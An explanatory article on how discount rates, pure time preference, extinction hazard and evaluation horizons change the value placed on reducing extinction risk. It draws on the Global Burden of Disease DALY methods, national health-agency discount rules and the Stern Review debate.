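# Discount rates and time horizons in valuing catastrophic-risk reduction

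## How time enters the expected burden of an extinction-level event

Discounting means giving a cost or benefit less weight the later it occurs. Governments and economists use it to compare spending today with returns that arrive over years or decades. For an event that could kill everyone, the choice of discount rate matters far more than usual, because the loss includes every year that people would otherwise have lived, however far off.

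A life-year is one year lived by one person. The expected burden of an event is its probability multiplied by the life-years it would destroy, so a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing a billion life-years has an expected burden of one million life-years.

If a disease kills a million people this year, each with another 40 years to live, the loss is 40 million life-years when every year counts equally, and about 23 million when the weight of a year falls by 3 per cent for each year of delay. If all of humanity, 8 billion people, died out this year, the loss at 3 per cent would be about 267 billion life-years. With no discounting, and a one-in-a-million chance each year that humanity would have ended anyway, the loss would be 8 quadrillion, which is 30,000 times as much. Removing the discount therefore lowers the break-even probability, at which extinction and the disease have the same expected burden,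 from about 1 in 11,000 to 1 in 200 million.

### One death

Health agencies measure disease in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs. WHO's *The Global Health Observatory* defines one DALY as the loss of the equivalent of one year of full health. A disease's total is the sum of the years lost to early death and the years of healthy life lost to illness. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025) applies such measures to 204 countries and territories. Extinction's burden comes only from early deaths, so it is the number of life-years lost.

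Larson (2013), in *Calculating disability-adjusted-life-years lost (DALYs) in discrete-time*, works through the case of a man who dies on his 55th birthday with ten years of life expectancy. A year that lies t years ahead gets the weight e^(−rt), where r is the discount rate. Adding up the weights from now until year L, the end of the life he would have had, gives

(1 − e^(−rL))/r

Discounted at 3 per cent, the ten lost years count as 8.64. A spreadsheet that counts each lost year at its beginning gives 8.79. Larson considers the difference too small to alter any ranking of health programmes. In his longer example, a woman develops bipolar depression at 35 and dies at 45, when she could have expected to live 34.73 more years. With a disability weight of 0.6 for the ten years of illness, she loses 40.73 DALYs undiscounted and 21.17 at 3 per cent.

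A child who dies with seventy years ahead loses 70 life-years without discounting and 29 with it. For eighty lost years, the discounted figure is about 30. The ratio between the two counts stays small because L, the number of years lost, cannot exceed a human lifespan. That limit does not apply to the extinction of the species.

### The Ramsey formula

Economists usually build a discount rate from a formula named after Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician:

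r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly rate at which the weight of an extra unit of consumption falls; for most purposes one can read "consumption" as money. Greaves (2017), in *Discounting for Public Policy*, explains what goes into it:

- δ is pure time preference, the rate at which well-being itself counts for less merely because it comes later.
- g is the yearly growth of average consumption per person.
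- η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its worth as people get richer. If η is 1, an extra pound does half as much good for someone who already consumes twice as much. If η is 2, it does a quarter as much.

The product ηg is the growth term. It lowers the weight of later money because the people who receive it will probably be richer.

The value of η is partly a matter of judgement. Greaves illustrates this with a thought experiment from the economist Arthur Okun, in which someone moves money from a rich person to a poor one in a leaky bucket. If the rich person's income falls from £100,000 to £60,000 and the poor person's rises from £20,000 to £30,000, three quarters of the transfer has leaked away. Anyone who thinks this outcome is neither better nor worse than the original implicitly chooses an η of about 1.2.

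The formula r = δ + ηg comes from a problem Ramsey (1928) posed in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*: how much of its income should a nation save? The formula is not in the paper, as Beard and Kaczmarek point out in *Existential Risk, Astronomical Waste, and the Reasonableness of a Pure Time Preference*, but it follows from one of his results in a few steps. Suppose a community earns interest r on its savings, so a pound of consumption put off for a year becomes 1 + r pounds. Waiting is worthwhile until the value of an extra pound falls enough over the year to offset the interest. On the best plan, if later well-being counts in full, that value therefore falls at the rate r. If the community discounts later well-being at δ, waiting is less worthwhile, and the value falls at only r − δ. But when consumption grows at g, the value of an extra pound falls at ηg. Setting r − δ equal to ηg gives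 the formula.

In his main analysis, Ramsey set δ to zero. He wrote that discounting later enjoyments is "ethically indefensible and arises merely from the weakness of the imagination", a judgement that economists and philosophers still dispute. But Beard and Kaczmarek quote an essay, published in 1931, in which Ramsey considers the eventual cooling of the world and the death of everything in it, and remarks that "its present value at compound discount is almost nothing".

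Where Ramsey discounts well-being in his 1928 paper, he uses a constant rate. In his illustration, well-being now is worth twice as much as well-being a century later and four times as much as well-being two centuries later, a rate of roughly 0.7 per cent a year. He kept the rate constant so that different generations would value the future consistently. If people in 1928 applied a high rate to their first fifty years and a low one afterwards, they would weigh the year 2000 against 2050 at the low rate, while people alive in 2000 would weigh the same two years at the high one. The generations would then disagree about the same choice even though they had the same preferences.

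### Money and years of life

Ramsey also insisted on separating the discount rate for money from the discount rate for well-being. Anyone who can borrow and lend at r must value £1 now and £(1 + r) in a year equally, since he can swap one for the other. His rate for money is therefore r, however he weighs present against future well-being. His rate for well-being can differ, because the well-being he gets from an extra pound may change as his spending changes.

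This distinction is decisive for counting life-years, because the growth term applies to money and not to years of life. The term rests on the fact that an extra pound does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If people in 2126 are four times as rich as people today, their wealth is no reason to count a year of their lives for less. It might be a reason to count it for more, if richer years are also better, though a plain count of life-years does not measure quality.

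The inputs that Greaves tabulates in *Discounting for climate change* show how large the error can be. The economist William Nordhaus used a δ of 1 per cent, an η of 2 and growth of 2 per cent, which makes r 5 per cent. Growth accounts for four of those five points. At 5 per cent, £1 of benefit a century from now is worth less than a penny today. A life-year a century from now, discounted only for pure time preference at 1 per cent, keeps 37 per cent of its weight. Discounting that life-year at 5 per cent instead would undercount it by a factor of about 55.

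Converting life-years into money does not remove the difference if the conversion is done properly. Suppose a year of life contains the same well-being whenever someone lives it. As people grow richer, an extra pound means less to them, so the year's value in pounds rises at ηg. Discounting those pounds at r = δ + ηg leaves a net rate of δ. An analyst who discounts at r but holds the price of a life-year fixed gives future life-years less weight because people will be richer. Greaves warns more generally that a single index of consumption can lead modellers to overlook changing relative prices, and the rising price of a life-year is a clear example.

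Another reason to be wary of the discount rate r here is that the Ramsey formula is meant for small projects that leave the path of consumption roughly unchanged, whereas extinction ends that path. It is therefore simpler to count life-years directly, which removes the growth term.

### Life-years at stake

That leaves pure time preference and the chance that the later years would never have arrived. The extinction hazard, h, is the assumed yearly probability that humanity ends from some other cause. If h is constant, the probability that people are still around t years from now is e^(−ht). An extinction today destroys only the years that people would have lived, so the expected burden weights each future year by this probability. Pure time preference gives a second weight, e^(−δt), and their product is e^(−(δ+h)t).

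Suppose now that the population would have stayed at N. The evaluation horizon, T, is the number of years after which the analysis stops counting. Adding up the weighted years from now until T gives the life-years at stake:

N(1 − e^(−(δ+h)T))/(δ+h)

This is Larson's expression for one death, extended to N simultaneous deaths, with δ + h replacing r and the horizon T replacing life expectancy. As T goes to infinity, the exponential term goes to zero and the result approaches N/(δ+h). That limit is about 33 life-years per person at a combined rate of 3 per cent, about 67 at 1.5 per cent, and 1,000 at 0.1 per cent.

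| δ + h per year | Horizon of 100 years | Horizon of 1,000 years | No horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 32 | 33 | 33 |
| 1.5% | 52 | 67 | 67 |
| 0.1% | 95 | 632 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001% | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 0 | 100 | 1,000 | no limit |

*Life-years at stake per member of a constant population, rounded.*

The choice of horizon matters little at a 3 per cent rate, where stopping after a century loses 5 per cent of the total, but at very low rates it determines nearly all of the total. A 100-year horizon also limits the effect of the rate, since cutting the rate from 3 per cent to zero only triples the total. With no time limit, discounting at rate δ + h gives the same total as counting the first 1/(δ + h) years in full and ignoring everything after them. At 3 per cent, that is about 33 years.

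The result also depends on the assumption of a constant population. If the population would have grown at n per cent a year, the denominator becomes δ + h − n. When δ + h is 1.5 per cent, growth of 0.5 per cent raises the multiplier from 67 to 100. If n is equal to or greater than δ + h, the sum over an unlimited horizon has no finite value.

One year's toll of a disease is bounded by human lifespans, but a disease that would otherwise persist has a toll every year, and permanent eradication prevents all of them. If each year's toll is D life-years, the sum over an unlimited horizon is D/(δ+h). When this sum is compared with the burden of extinction, δ + h cancels and the ratio is N to D, which changes with discounting only as much as D does. The enormous sensitivity to discounting arises when the permanent loss of humanity is compared with a single year of illness and death. That comparison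 is right for money that treats this year's patients but wrong for a programme that could end the disease for good.

### Counting only people now alive

The formula counts the years that future people would have lived as losses even if those people are never born, which is a substantive ethical position. Greaves notes that the standard discounting framework takes population size as given, and that anyone who uses its value function to compare populations of different sizes is committed to total utilitarianism, the view that an outcome is better the more total well-being it contains. Valuing the loss from extinction requires such a comparison because extinction reduces all later populations to zero.

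Those who reject that position can sum only the remaining years of people alive when the catastrophe strikes. If there are N of them with L years left each, this present-lives count is

N(1 − e^(−δL))/δ

or simply NL when δ is zero. Mathematically it is the earlier formula with a horizon of L years and h left out, which changes little, since a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year removes only 2 per cent of the total over 40 years. But the horizon has a different source. An analyst who picks a T of 40 years has decided how far ahead to look. In the present-lives count nobody picks a date: the sum ends because the people whose lives count would have died by then.

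With L at 40 years, the multiplier for people now alive is 40 undiscounted and 23 at 3 per cent. Including every future generation raises the 3 per cent figure to 33, an increase of less than half. A person who discounts life-years at 3 per cent therefore comes close to counting only present lives, whatever they believe about future people. With no pure time preference and a hazard of one in a million, including future generations raises the total 25,000-fold.

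Using an average L is a simplification, and it somewhat overstates the loss when δ is positive. If half the population has 10 years left and the other half 70, the average is still 40, but the multiplier at 3 per cent is 19 rather than 23. Beard and Kaczmarek suggest a different shortcut for the strictest version of the view that only existing people matter, which is to make the discount rate track ordinary human mortality (about 0.8 per cent a year in 2021) instead of the risk of extinction. As a constant rate, 0.8 per cent is far too low, since it implies 125 remaining years per person. Remaining life expectancy is the safer input because the 0.8 per cent describes a population that births keep young, while the people now alive will die at a faster rate as they age.

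### A value judgement and a forecast

In the life-years formula, the rate of pure time preference (δ) and the hazard rate (h) appear only as a sum. A pure time preference of 0.1 per cent with no hazard gives a multiplier of 1,000, and so does a hazard of 0.1 per cent with no pure time preference. Readers therefore cannot tell from a total which of the two its author meant, and published tables sometimes fail to distinguish them. Greaves lists 0.1 per cent as the δ of the Stern Review, the British government's 2006 study of climate change, but adds that the figure actually represents the risk of extinction.

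δ and h nevertheless depend on different things. Someone with a positive δ gives less weight to a life in 2126 even if that life is certain to occur, while someone with a positive h and no δ gives it full weight, multiplied by the probability that anyone is there to live it. If astronomers rule out an asteroid impact, everyone has a reason to lower h but not to change δ.

Reading a discount rate as an annual probability of extinction helps show what the rate contains. A rate of 3 per cent would mean a 95 per cent chance that humanity ends within a century. Hardly anyone who discounts at 3 per cent believes that, so when the rate is applied to life-years, nearly all of it must be pure time preference. Even an annual probability of 0.1 per cent is a strong claim if it holds forever, since it leaves humanity about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting another ten thousand years.

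Some philosophers, including Derek Parfit, would keep extinction risk out of the discount rate and include it in the expected costs and benefits instead. Beard and Kaczmarek regard this as partly a dispute over terminology, since the calculations give the same result. They do see reasons to set the rate above or below the estimated hazard. People who dislike uncertainty might discount by more, and people who care especially about the futures in which humanity survives might discount by less. The rate would then no longer be purely a forecast, and some of it would belong with δ.

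Beard and Kaczmarek argue that only background risk, the part that the decision leaves unchanged, belongs in the discount rate. If a programme would reduce some threat, that reduction is its benefit, so the analyst has to count the well-being at stake in full instead of including the threat in a fixed discount rate. This rule does not apply to δ, which stays the same whatever the programme does to the risk.

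## The Global Burden of Disease study: from 3 per cent discounting to none

For more than thirty years, public-health researchers have been deciding how much weight to give later years of life. Their main reference work, the Global Burden of Disease study, estimates how many years of healthy life each disease and injury takes away. Its early rounds discounted those years at 3 per cent. Since the 2010 round, it has counted them all equally.

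The study began in 1991 and published its first results, for 106 conditions in eight world regions, in 1993 (Bhutta 2025, *Global Burden of Disease 2023*). The DALY dates from the same years, when the World Bank needed a measure for comparing health across countries in its 1993 report *Investing in Health* (*Quantifying burden of disease to support public health policy in Belgium*). The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) at the University of Washington has hosted the study since 2010.

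### From a death to years of life lost

Hay and colleagues start from the number of deaths by cause, age, sex, place and year. For each age they look up a standard life expectancy, meaning the further years someone of that age could expect to live under good conditions. They multiply it by the number of deaths at that age and add up the results. The standard is the same everywhere, so the death of a five-year-old counts as much in Chad as in Japan.

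*Measuring the Burden of Neglected Tropical Diseases* describes total DALYs as the gap between a population's current health and an ideal in which everyone lives into old age in full health. The lost years therefore stop at the end of the standard life. Someone who dies at 5 loses the rest of one long life. The total excludes the children and grandchildren that person might have had, because people who are never born have no health to lose.

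Take a child who dies at 5 and would otherwise have lived to 70. (These are round numbers, not the study's own standard.) Without discounting, the loss is 65 years. At 3 per cent it is

(1 − e^(−0.03 × 65))/0.03 = 28.6

The first 30 of the lost years supply 19.8 of that total, and the other 35 only 8.8.

### Age weights

The original study also weighted each lost year by the age at which the person would have lived it. The weight for a year at age x is Cxe^(−βx), where C is 0.1658 and β is 0.04. It rises from zero at birth to about 1.5 at age 25 and then declines. A year lost between the ages of roughly 9 and 55 therefore counts as more than one year. IHME puts the peak at 22, but the published constants give a peak at 25.

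*Economic Costs Associated with Motorbike Accidents in Kathmandu, Nepal* reproduces the full formula, which combines age weighting with discounting. Without the age weights, the formula reduces to the expression used above for the child.

| Death | No weights | 3% discount | 3% discount and age weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 5, losing 65 years | 65 | 28.6 | 35.7 |
| At 30, losing 40 years | 40 | 23.3 | 27.9 |
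| At 70, losing 10 years | 10 | 8.6 | 5.4 |

*Years of life lost for one death, calculated from the study's original constants.*

Without discounting or age weights, the child's death counts 6.5 times as much as the death at 70. Discounting cuts the ratio to 3.3, and adding age weights raises it to 6.6, because the child loses all the heavily weighted years of early adulthood. The two adjustments do not cancel for the death at 30, which counts 62 per cent as much as the child's without them and 78 per cent as much with both.

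According to *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*, the case for age weights was that a society may value some age groups more than others and want its burden figures to reflect this. Discounting came from economics. Attema, Brouwer and Claxton (2018), in *Discounting in Economic Evaluations*, report that health economists normally discounted money and health at the same rate, between 3 and 6 per cent. The Global Burden of Disease study's 3 per cent was at the low end of that range.

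*Health statistics and information systems*, a WHO page on methods, shows that the 1990 round used both discounting and age weighting, the 2001–2 round kept discounting but weighted all ages equally, and the 2004 update used both again. Anyone comparing DALYs from different rounds therefore has to check which adjustments they include.

### Why the study dropped both weights

The 2010 round applied neither age weights nor a discount to deaths or illness, according to *Disability adjusted life years (DALYs) for 291 diseases and injuries*. IHME attributes the change to criticism and to consultation with a network of philosophers, ethicists and economists. *Systematic review of general burden of disease studies using disability-adjusted life years* lists the objections to age weights: a lost year of healthy life is equally bad at any age, the weights had no empirical foundation, and they did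 not reflect societies' actual values. *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments* gives the more practical reason that DALYs are simpler to calculate and interpret without the weights.

Another change in the same round reduced the role of discounting. Researchers had previously measured illness by multiplying the year's new cases by how long each would last, so a case that began in 1990 could add losses from decades later. From 2010 they multiplied the number of people ill during the year by the severity of the illness. Those losses all fall within the year, so they need no discount. Only deaths still added future losses to the total, and discounting those alone would have made death look less serious relative to illness.

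### The burden in 2023

Hay and colleagues estimate the worldwide burden in 2023 at 2.80 billion DALYs, with an uncertainty range of 2.57 to 3.08 billion. Early death accounts for 1.81 billion (1.78 to 1.84 billion) and illness for 990 million (756 million to 1.28 billion), so the estimate for early death is much more precise.

WHO makes separate estimates, including one of 61 million deaths in 2023 (Anderson 2026, *COVID-19 Drops Out Of World's Top 10 Causes Of Death*). Dividing the 1.81 billion lost years by those deaths gives about 30 years per death. That is far fewer than a child loses, because most people who die are old.

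After adjusting for changes in the age of the population, Hay and colleagues find that the DALY rate from tuberculosis fell by 42 per cent between 2010 and 2023, and the rate from malaria by 21 per cent. The malaria estimate is uncertain, with a range from 5 to 45 per cent. Smith (2026) notes in *WHO report* that the decline in tuberculosis was too slow to meet WHO's 2025 goal for deaths. Neonatal disorders remain a much larger burden on the young. They caused 170 million DALYs in 2023, second only to ischaemic heart disease at 193 million.

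Each round of the study recalculates the burden for every earlier year, so the totals can change even if the weights don't. The 2010 round estimated the burden in 2010 at 2.49 billion DALYs, which the 2023 round revised to 2.64 billion.

### Rates for deciding what to fund

Dropping the discount was easier for a measure of burden than it would be for a study of spending, which may have to compare a cost this year with a benefit decades away. Agencies that decide which treatments to fund usually compare them by cost per healthy year gained, and nearly all these agencies still discount the healthy years. They normally use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), which measures health gained, whereas the DALY measures health lost.

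Attema and colleagues collected the official discount rates of more than twenty countries as of 2018. The most common rate was 5 per cent, followed by 3 per cent. Most countries used the same rate for money and health, often without a clear justification, but four (Belgium, the Netherlands, Poland and Russia) used a lower rate for health.

| Rule | Rate for costs | Rate for health | Value of 65 lost years | Weight of a healthy year 30 years away |
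|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 5% | 0% | 65 | 100% |
| Netherlands | 4% | 1.5% | 41.5 | 64% |
| Canada | 1.5% | 1.5% | 41.5 | 64% |
| US panel | 3% | 3% | 28.6 | 41% |
| NICE | 3.5% | 3.5% | 25.6 | 35% |
| Australia | 5% | 5% | 19.2 | 22% |

*Rates from Attema and colleagues, as of 2018. The last two columns apply each health rate continuously.*

NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund. Until 2004 it discounted costs at 6 per cent and health effects at 1.5 per cent. It then moved to 3.5 per cent for both, with lower rates for effects more than 30 years away. The 3.5 per cent rate matches the UK Treasury's general rate. It consists of 2 per cent for income growth, 1 per cent for catastrophic risk and 0.5 per cent for pure time preference. Without the growth term, which does not apply to years of life,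 the rate would be 1.5 per cent.

NICE already allowed 1.5 per cent for some treatments that restore health for a very long time, normally at least 30 years. Attema and colleagues report that this exception was heavily criticised as inconsistent, and that there was a risk companies would present their drugs so as to qualify. In *NICE's Discounting Review*, O'Mahony, Paulden and McCabe (2021) discuss a proposal to abolish the favourable special cases and cut the standard rate to 1.5 per cent. The lower rate would make many treatments look cheaper per healthy year, so NICE might also have had to lower the maximum it was willing to pay for a healthy year. An agreement between the government and the pharmaceutical industry was an obstacle to lowering that maximum.

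In the United States, an expert panel on cost-effectiveness in health and medicine recommends discounting both costs and health at 3 per cent, a rate that some economists consider too high. iDSI's *Time Horizon*, part of a standard evaluation method called the Gates Reference Case, sets the same rate so that studies from different countries are comparable. It encourages analysts to also report other rates if they can justify them, and gives separate advice for costs and effects that last more than 30 years.

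Time horizons vary with the intervention. A study of hip replacement can stop when the patients die, but a study of a vaccine may need to run longer, because reducing the spread of infection can protect people not yet born. WHO-CHOICE, WHO's programme for comparing health interventions, has modelled costs and benefits over 100 years. Unlike a table of one year's deaths, a model that long can include people born after the intervention starts.

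### The postponement argument

Emmett Keeler and Shan Cretin made the best-known argument for discounting money and health at the same rate. Attema and colleagues describe the argument and the replies to it. Suppose a programme costs £1 million and saves 1,000 healthy years, no matter when it starts. If it starts today, it costs £1,000 per healthy year.

Under NICE's old rates of 6 per cent for costs and 1.5 per cent for health, waiting a year cuts the present value of the cost by nearly 6 per cent but that of the health gain by only 1.5 per cent. The cost per healthy year drops from £1,000 to £958. It falls to £648 after a ten-year wait and £272 after thirty years. Another year's delay always improves the ratio, so an agency seeking the best ratio would never start. If both rates are the same, the cost and the health gain shrink by the same proportion, and the ratio stays at £1,000 however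 long the agency waits.

Milton Weinstein and William Stason also concluded that health and money should have the same discount rate, but for a different reason. They argued that two programmes that differ only in when they happen should have equal priority, which requires equal rates. Their argument assumes that the money value of a healthy year stays constant. Attema and colleagues expect it to rise with incomes, in which case the rate for health should be the rate for money minus the growth in that value. A money rate of 4 per cent and growth of 2.5 per cent would justify the Dutch rate of 1.5 per cent for health, though Attema and colleagues think that growth figure is rather high.

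The rising value of health also weakens the postponement argument, provided the agency wants the largest net benefit instead of the lowest ratio of cost to benefit. If costs are discounted at 6 per cent and health at 1.5 per cent, a year's delay saves about 6 per cent of the cost but loses about 1.5 per cent of the benefit. Waiting is worthwhile only while the benefit is worth less than four times the cost. A programme already above that threshold should begin at once, and one below it will eventually cross it, because the benefit grows relative to the cost. The argument for endless delay holds only if the rate for health is zero and the rate for money is positive, since waiting then saves money and loses no benefit.

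Another reply is that nobody has ever observed endless postponement, even in Britain before 2004 or in the Netherlands since. This is weak evidence, because an agency like NICE mostly decides whether to fund treatments that companies submit, and seldom considers whether to fund them in 2050 instead. Attema and colleagues themselves accept that the practice of these countries does not refute the theory.

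A third response starts from a fixed health budget, where money for a new treatment has to come from other patients' care, and those patients lose health as a result. Suppose £15,000 of spending at the margin produces one healthy year. A treatment costing £30,000 then has to gain more than two healthy years to be worthwhile. If the price of producing a healthy year rises over time, a future pound displaces less health than a pound does now, so future costs should be discounted at a higher rate than future health. If that price stays constant, the two rates should be equal. On this view, whether the rates should differ, and by how much, depends on a forecast of the productivity of health care.

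Unequal discount rates let an analyst make a programme look more cost-effective by discounting everything back to a year well before it begins, or by adding more future generations of patients to the model. Attema and colleagues describe a proposal to prevent the first of these by fixing the year to which everything is discounted, for instance as the year when treatment starts. They consider the problem of comparing models with different numbers of generations unsolved.

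The postponement argument assumes that a programme does as much good later as now. That can be true of an ordinary health programme such as a vaccination campaign, which may protect next year's children instead of this year's if it starts a year late, but a programme against extinction protects nobody if it starts after the catastrophe. If a risk is spread evenly over the next 30 years and a programme could remove it immediately, each year's delay in starting loses about a thirtieth of the benefit. So even an analyst who discounts costs but gives later life-years full weight has a reason not to wait.

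### Extinction in a burden table

Suppose a catastrophe killed all 8 billion people in one year, with an average of 40 years of life left each. Under the burden study's method, the loss would be 320 billion life-years, counting only people alive at the time and without discounting. That is about 114 times the burden of all disease and injury in 2023, so a roughly 0.9 per cent chance of extinction would have an expected burden equal to that year's total.

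Because a count of life-years lost leaves out future generations, dropping the 3 per cent discount raises the loss from extinction by a factor of only about 1.7 to 2.1, depending on how unevenly the remaining years of life are spread across the population. The loss from a five-year-old's death rises by a factor of 2.3. Extinction therefore counts for slightly less, relative to a disease that kills young children, than it did with discounting.

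The timing of the deaths matters more, because a burden table for 2026 covers only deaths and illness from 2026. Even a 90 per cent chance of extinction in 2056 would add nothing to it. The study's estimates for risk factors do not capture this future risk either. Hay and colleagues estimate the burden due to smoking, for example, by multiplying the existing disease burden by the share that would disappear if nobody had smoked. Human extinction has caused no deaths so far, so any share of its current burden is zero.

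A cost-effectiveness study can include the risk in 2056, but it discounts the loss both for the 30-year wait and over the years each victim would have lived after that. At 3 per cent, someone who dies in 30 years with 40 years left loses 9.5 discounted life-years, so three such deaths count for about as much as the death of one five-year-old today. Each death loses 7.5 discounted life-years at NICE's 3.5 per cent and 19 at 1.5 per cent. NICE's rate includes 1 per cent a year for catastrophic risk, which should not cover any risk that the programme would remove.

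Some of the people at risk in 2056 are not yet born, so a study counts them only if it adds each year's births to today's population. Extending such a model to 100 years would also include people who would have been born after the catastrophe, but at a 3 per cent discount rate they would raise the loss by less than half.

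## The Stern Review: a discount rate built from the risk of extinction

Health economists mostly took their 3 per cent from convention. Nicholas Stern, the economist who led the British government's 2006 study of climate change, instead asked with his team what could justify giving later well-being less weight than present well-being. They accepted only one reason, the chance that humanity might end before the later people are born. They put that chance at 0.1 per cent a year and used it as their δ. In the life-years formula, this is a hazard of 0.1 per cent with a pure time preference of zero.

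The ethical premise is that people who will exist have the same claim on our attention whenever they are born. Dasgupta (2006), a severe critic of the Review, accepts this premise in *Accounting for well-being* but objects to the growth term. He agrees that the trade-off between present and future well-being should be roughly one to one, and he has "little problem" with 0.1 per cent.

### What a constant hazard implies

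A technical annex to the Review's second chapter tests several discount rates by treating each as a yearly chance of extinction. Its figures follow from the survival formula e^(−ht), where h is the yearly risk and t is the number of years. At 0.1 per cent, humanity has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a century, compared with about 37 per cent at 1 per cent.

| Yearly hazard | 10 years | 100 years | 1,000 years | 10,000 years |
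|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 |
| 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 0.7% | effectively zero |
| 1% | 90% | 37% | 1 in 22,000 | effectively zero |
| 1.5% | 86% | 22% | 1 in 3.3 million | effectively zero |

*Chance that humanity survives, calculated from e^(−ht).*

The annex concedes that Stern's own figure, which implies a nearly 10 per cent chance of extinction in a century, seems high, and that humanity's survival so far would be remarkable if the same hazard had applied in the past. Our species is roughly 300,000 years old, and the chance of lasting that long at 0.1 per cent a year is about e^(−300). The record is weaker evidence than that number suggests, because only survivors can observe it and because it provides little evidence about dangers people have created since 1945. But a constant hazard of 0.1 per cent a year is hard to defend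 over very long periods.

The error may not matter much for Stern's purpose. If the true hazard is a tenth as high, the weight on a benefit a century away, such as the protection from a sea wall, rises only from 90 per cent to 99 per cent. But the life-years at stake in extinction, counted with no horizon, rise tenfold, from 1,000 to 10,000 per person.

The Review also never put a value on extinction. It used the risk of extinction only to discount other losses, at a rate that climate policy could not change. Valuing a programme that lowers the risk of extinction requires a different calculation.

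### Damage after 2200

Stern's team estimated the cost of climate change with PAGE, a computer model built by Chris Hope of Cambridge that links emissions, warming and economic losses. Yohe (2006), in *Some thoughts on the damage estimates presented in the Stern Review*, explains how the team reduced the model's output to a single number. They ran the model 1,000 times, with different assumptions about the climate and the damage, and calculated the average discounted well-being across the runs. They then looked for a path on which consumption grows steadily at 1.3 per cent a year, with no uncertainty, and which gives the same discounted well-being. The cost of climate change is the percentage by which this path starts below the equivalent path without climate damage.

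A cost of 5 per cent therefore means that climate change is as bad as losing 5 per cent of consumption every year, for ever, not that people were 5 per cent poorer in 2006.

The model's runs ended in 2200, but the team added a residual term for all later losses, so the evaluation horizon was in effect unlimited. Only the 0.1 per cent hazard made later years count for less. The discount rate therefore had a very large influence on the total, as Yohe found when he recalculated the damage at higher rates.

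| Damage included | Stern, 0.1% | Yohe, 0.1% | Yohe, 1% | Yohe, 2% | Yohe, 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market losses and catastrophe | 5.0% | 4.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| The same, with a more sensitive climate | 6.9% | 5.7% | 2.1% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| The same, with non-market losses added | 14.4% | 10.7% | 3.7% | 1.8% | 1.1% |

*Average loss as a percentage of consumption, at different values of δ.*

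His figures at 0.1 per cent are lower than Stern's because he worked from an approximation of the average path instead of all 1,000 runs. In his own columns, raising δ to 1 per cent cuts the estimated damage by about two thirds, and raising it to 3 per cent cuts it by about nine tenths. The "catastrophe" in the first row is a large loss of regional economic activity, not extinction, and it becomes possible at about 5°C of warming.

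The discounted total falls by more than the table shows, because the table measures the loss relative to future consumption, and a higher δ also shrinks the discounted value of that consumption. With a constant population and no time horizon, each person's future has a weight of 1,000 years at 0.1 per cent and 33 years at 3 per cent. The largest loss in the table therefore shrinks roughly 300-fold in absolute terms, compared with tenfold relative to future consumption.

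Yohe attributes 52 to 57 per cent of the damage to the years after 2200 at a rate of 0.1 per cent, 16 to 19 per cent at a rate of 1 per cent, and at most 3 per cent at a rate of 3 per cent. The estimate at 0.1 per cent looks low unless losses shrink after 2200. If climate change took the same fraction of consumption every year from now on, 82 per cent of the loss at that rate would fall more than 200 years away. Real damage starts small and grows, which should make the later share even larger.

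### The growth term

In *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, the Harvard economist Weitzman (2007) reduced the dispute to two dates, now and a century from now. He starts from the Ramsey formula, r = δ + ηg. Stern's values were 0.1 per cent for δ, 1 for η and 1.3 per cent for growth (g), which make r 1.4 per cent. Weitzman guesses that most economists would prefer a "trio of twos" (2 per cent for δ, 2 for η and 2 per cent for g), which makes r 6 per cent. The present value of a loss a century away is a hundred times as large at 1.4 per cent as at 6 per cent.

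He then asks whether it is worth giving up 1 per cent of GDP now to avoid losing 5 per cent of GDP in a hundred years. The benefit grows with GDP at rate g, and discounting shrinks it at rate r, so the ratio of benefit to cost is 5e^(−100(r − g)). This ratio is 4.5 with Stern's numbers and about 0.09 with the trio of twos.

The gap r − g equals δ + (η − 1)g. The Stern Review set η to 1, which leaves only δ, however fast the economy grows. Growth cancels out because future people are richer and value an extra pound less, but the same percentage of their income is more pounds, and the two effects offset each other exactly. The total for a permanent percentage loss therefore depends on 1/δ, as it does for a stream of life-years.

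| δ | η | Growth | r | Benefit ÷ cost | Weight of a life-year in 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | 4.5 | 90% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | 0.61 | 90% |
| 2% | 1 | 2% | 4% | 0.68 | 14% |
| 2% | 2 | 2% | 6% | 0.09 | 14% |
| 1% | 2.5 | 2% | 6% | 0.09 | 37% |
| 0% | 3 | 2% | 6% | 0.09 | 100% |

*The first row uses Stern's values. The last column applies δ alone.*

If growth is 2 per cent, raising either δ to 2 per cent or η to 2 makes the project fail. At Stern's growth rate of 1.3 per cent, the project is still just worthwhile with an η of 2, at a ratio of about 1.2. Weitzman considers the combinations in the last three rows reasonable, and all three produce the same result for money but very different results for life-years. An economist who rejects Stern's climate policy using a δ of zero and an η of 3 must still give a life in 2126 full weight, so evidence that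 economists favour a 6 per cent rate for money is almost no guide to how they should view extinction.

Dasgupta argues that η = 1 gives too little weight to inequality between rich and poor generations. He tests it by asking how much a nation should save if investments return 4 per cent a year. On the best plan, consumption grows by (4 − δ)/η per cent a year, which is 3.9 per cent. If saving is the only source of growth, the nation must reinvest 3.9 of the 4 percentage points it earns, or 97.5 per cent of its income. Britain saved about 15 per cent at the time.

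With an η of 2 the same calculation gives 49 per cent, and with an η of 3 it gives 33 per cent. The assumption that all growth comes from saving matters as much. If growth of 1.3 per cent comes instead from new technology, capital receives a third of national income, and Stern's parameter values imply a return of 1.4 per cent, then keeping the capital stock growing as fast as the economy takes about 31 per cent of income. That is still twice what Britain saved, but it no longer requires each generation to impoverish itself for the next.

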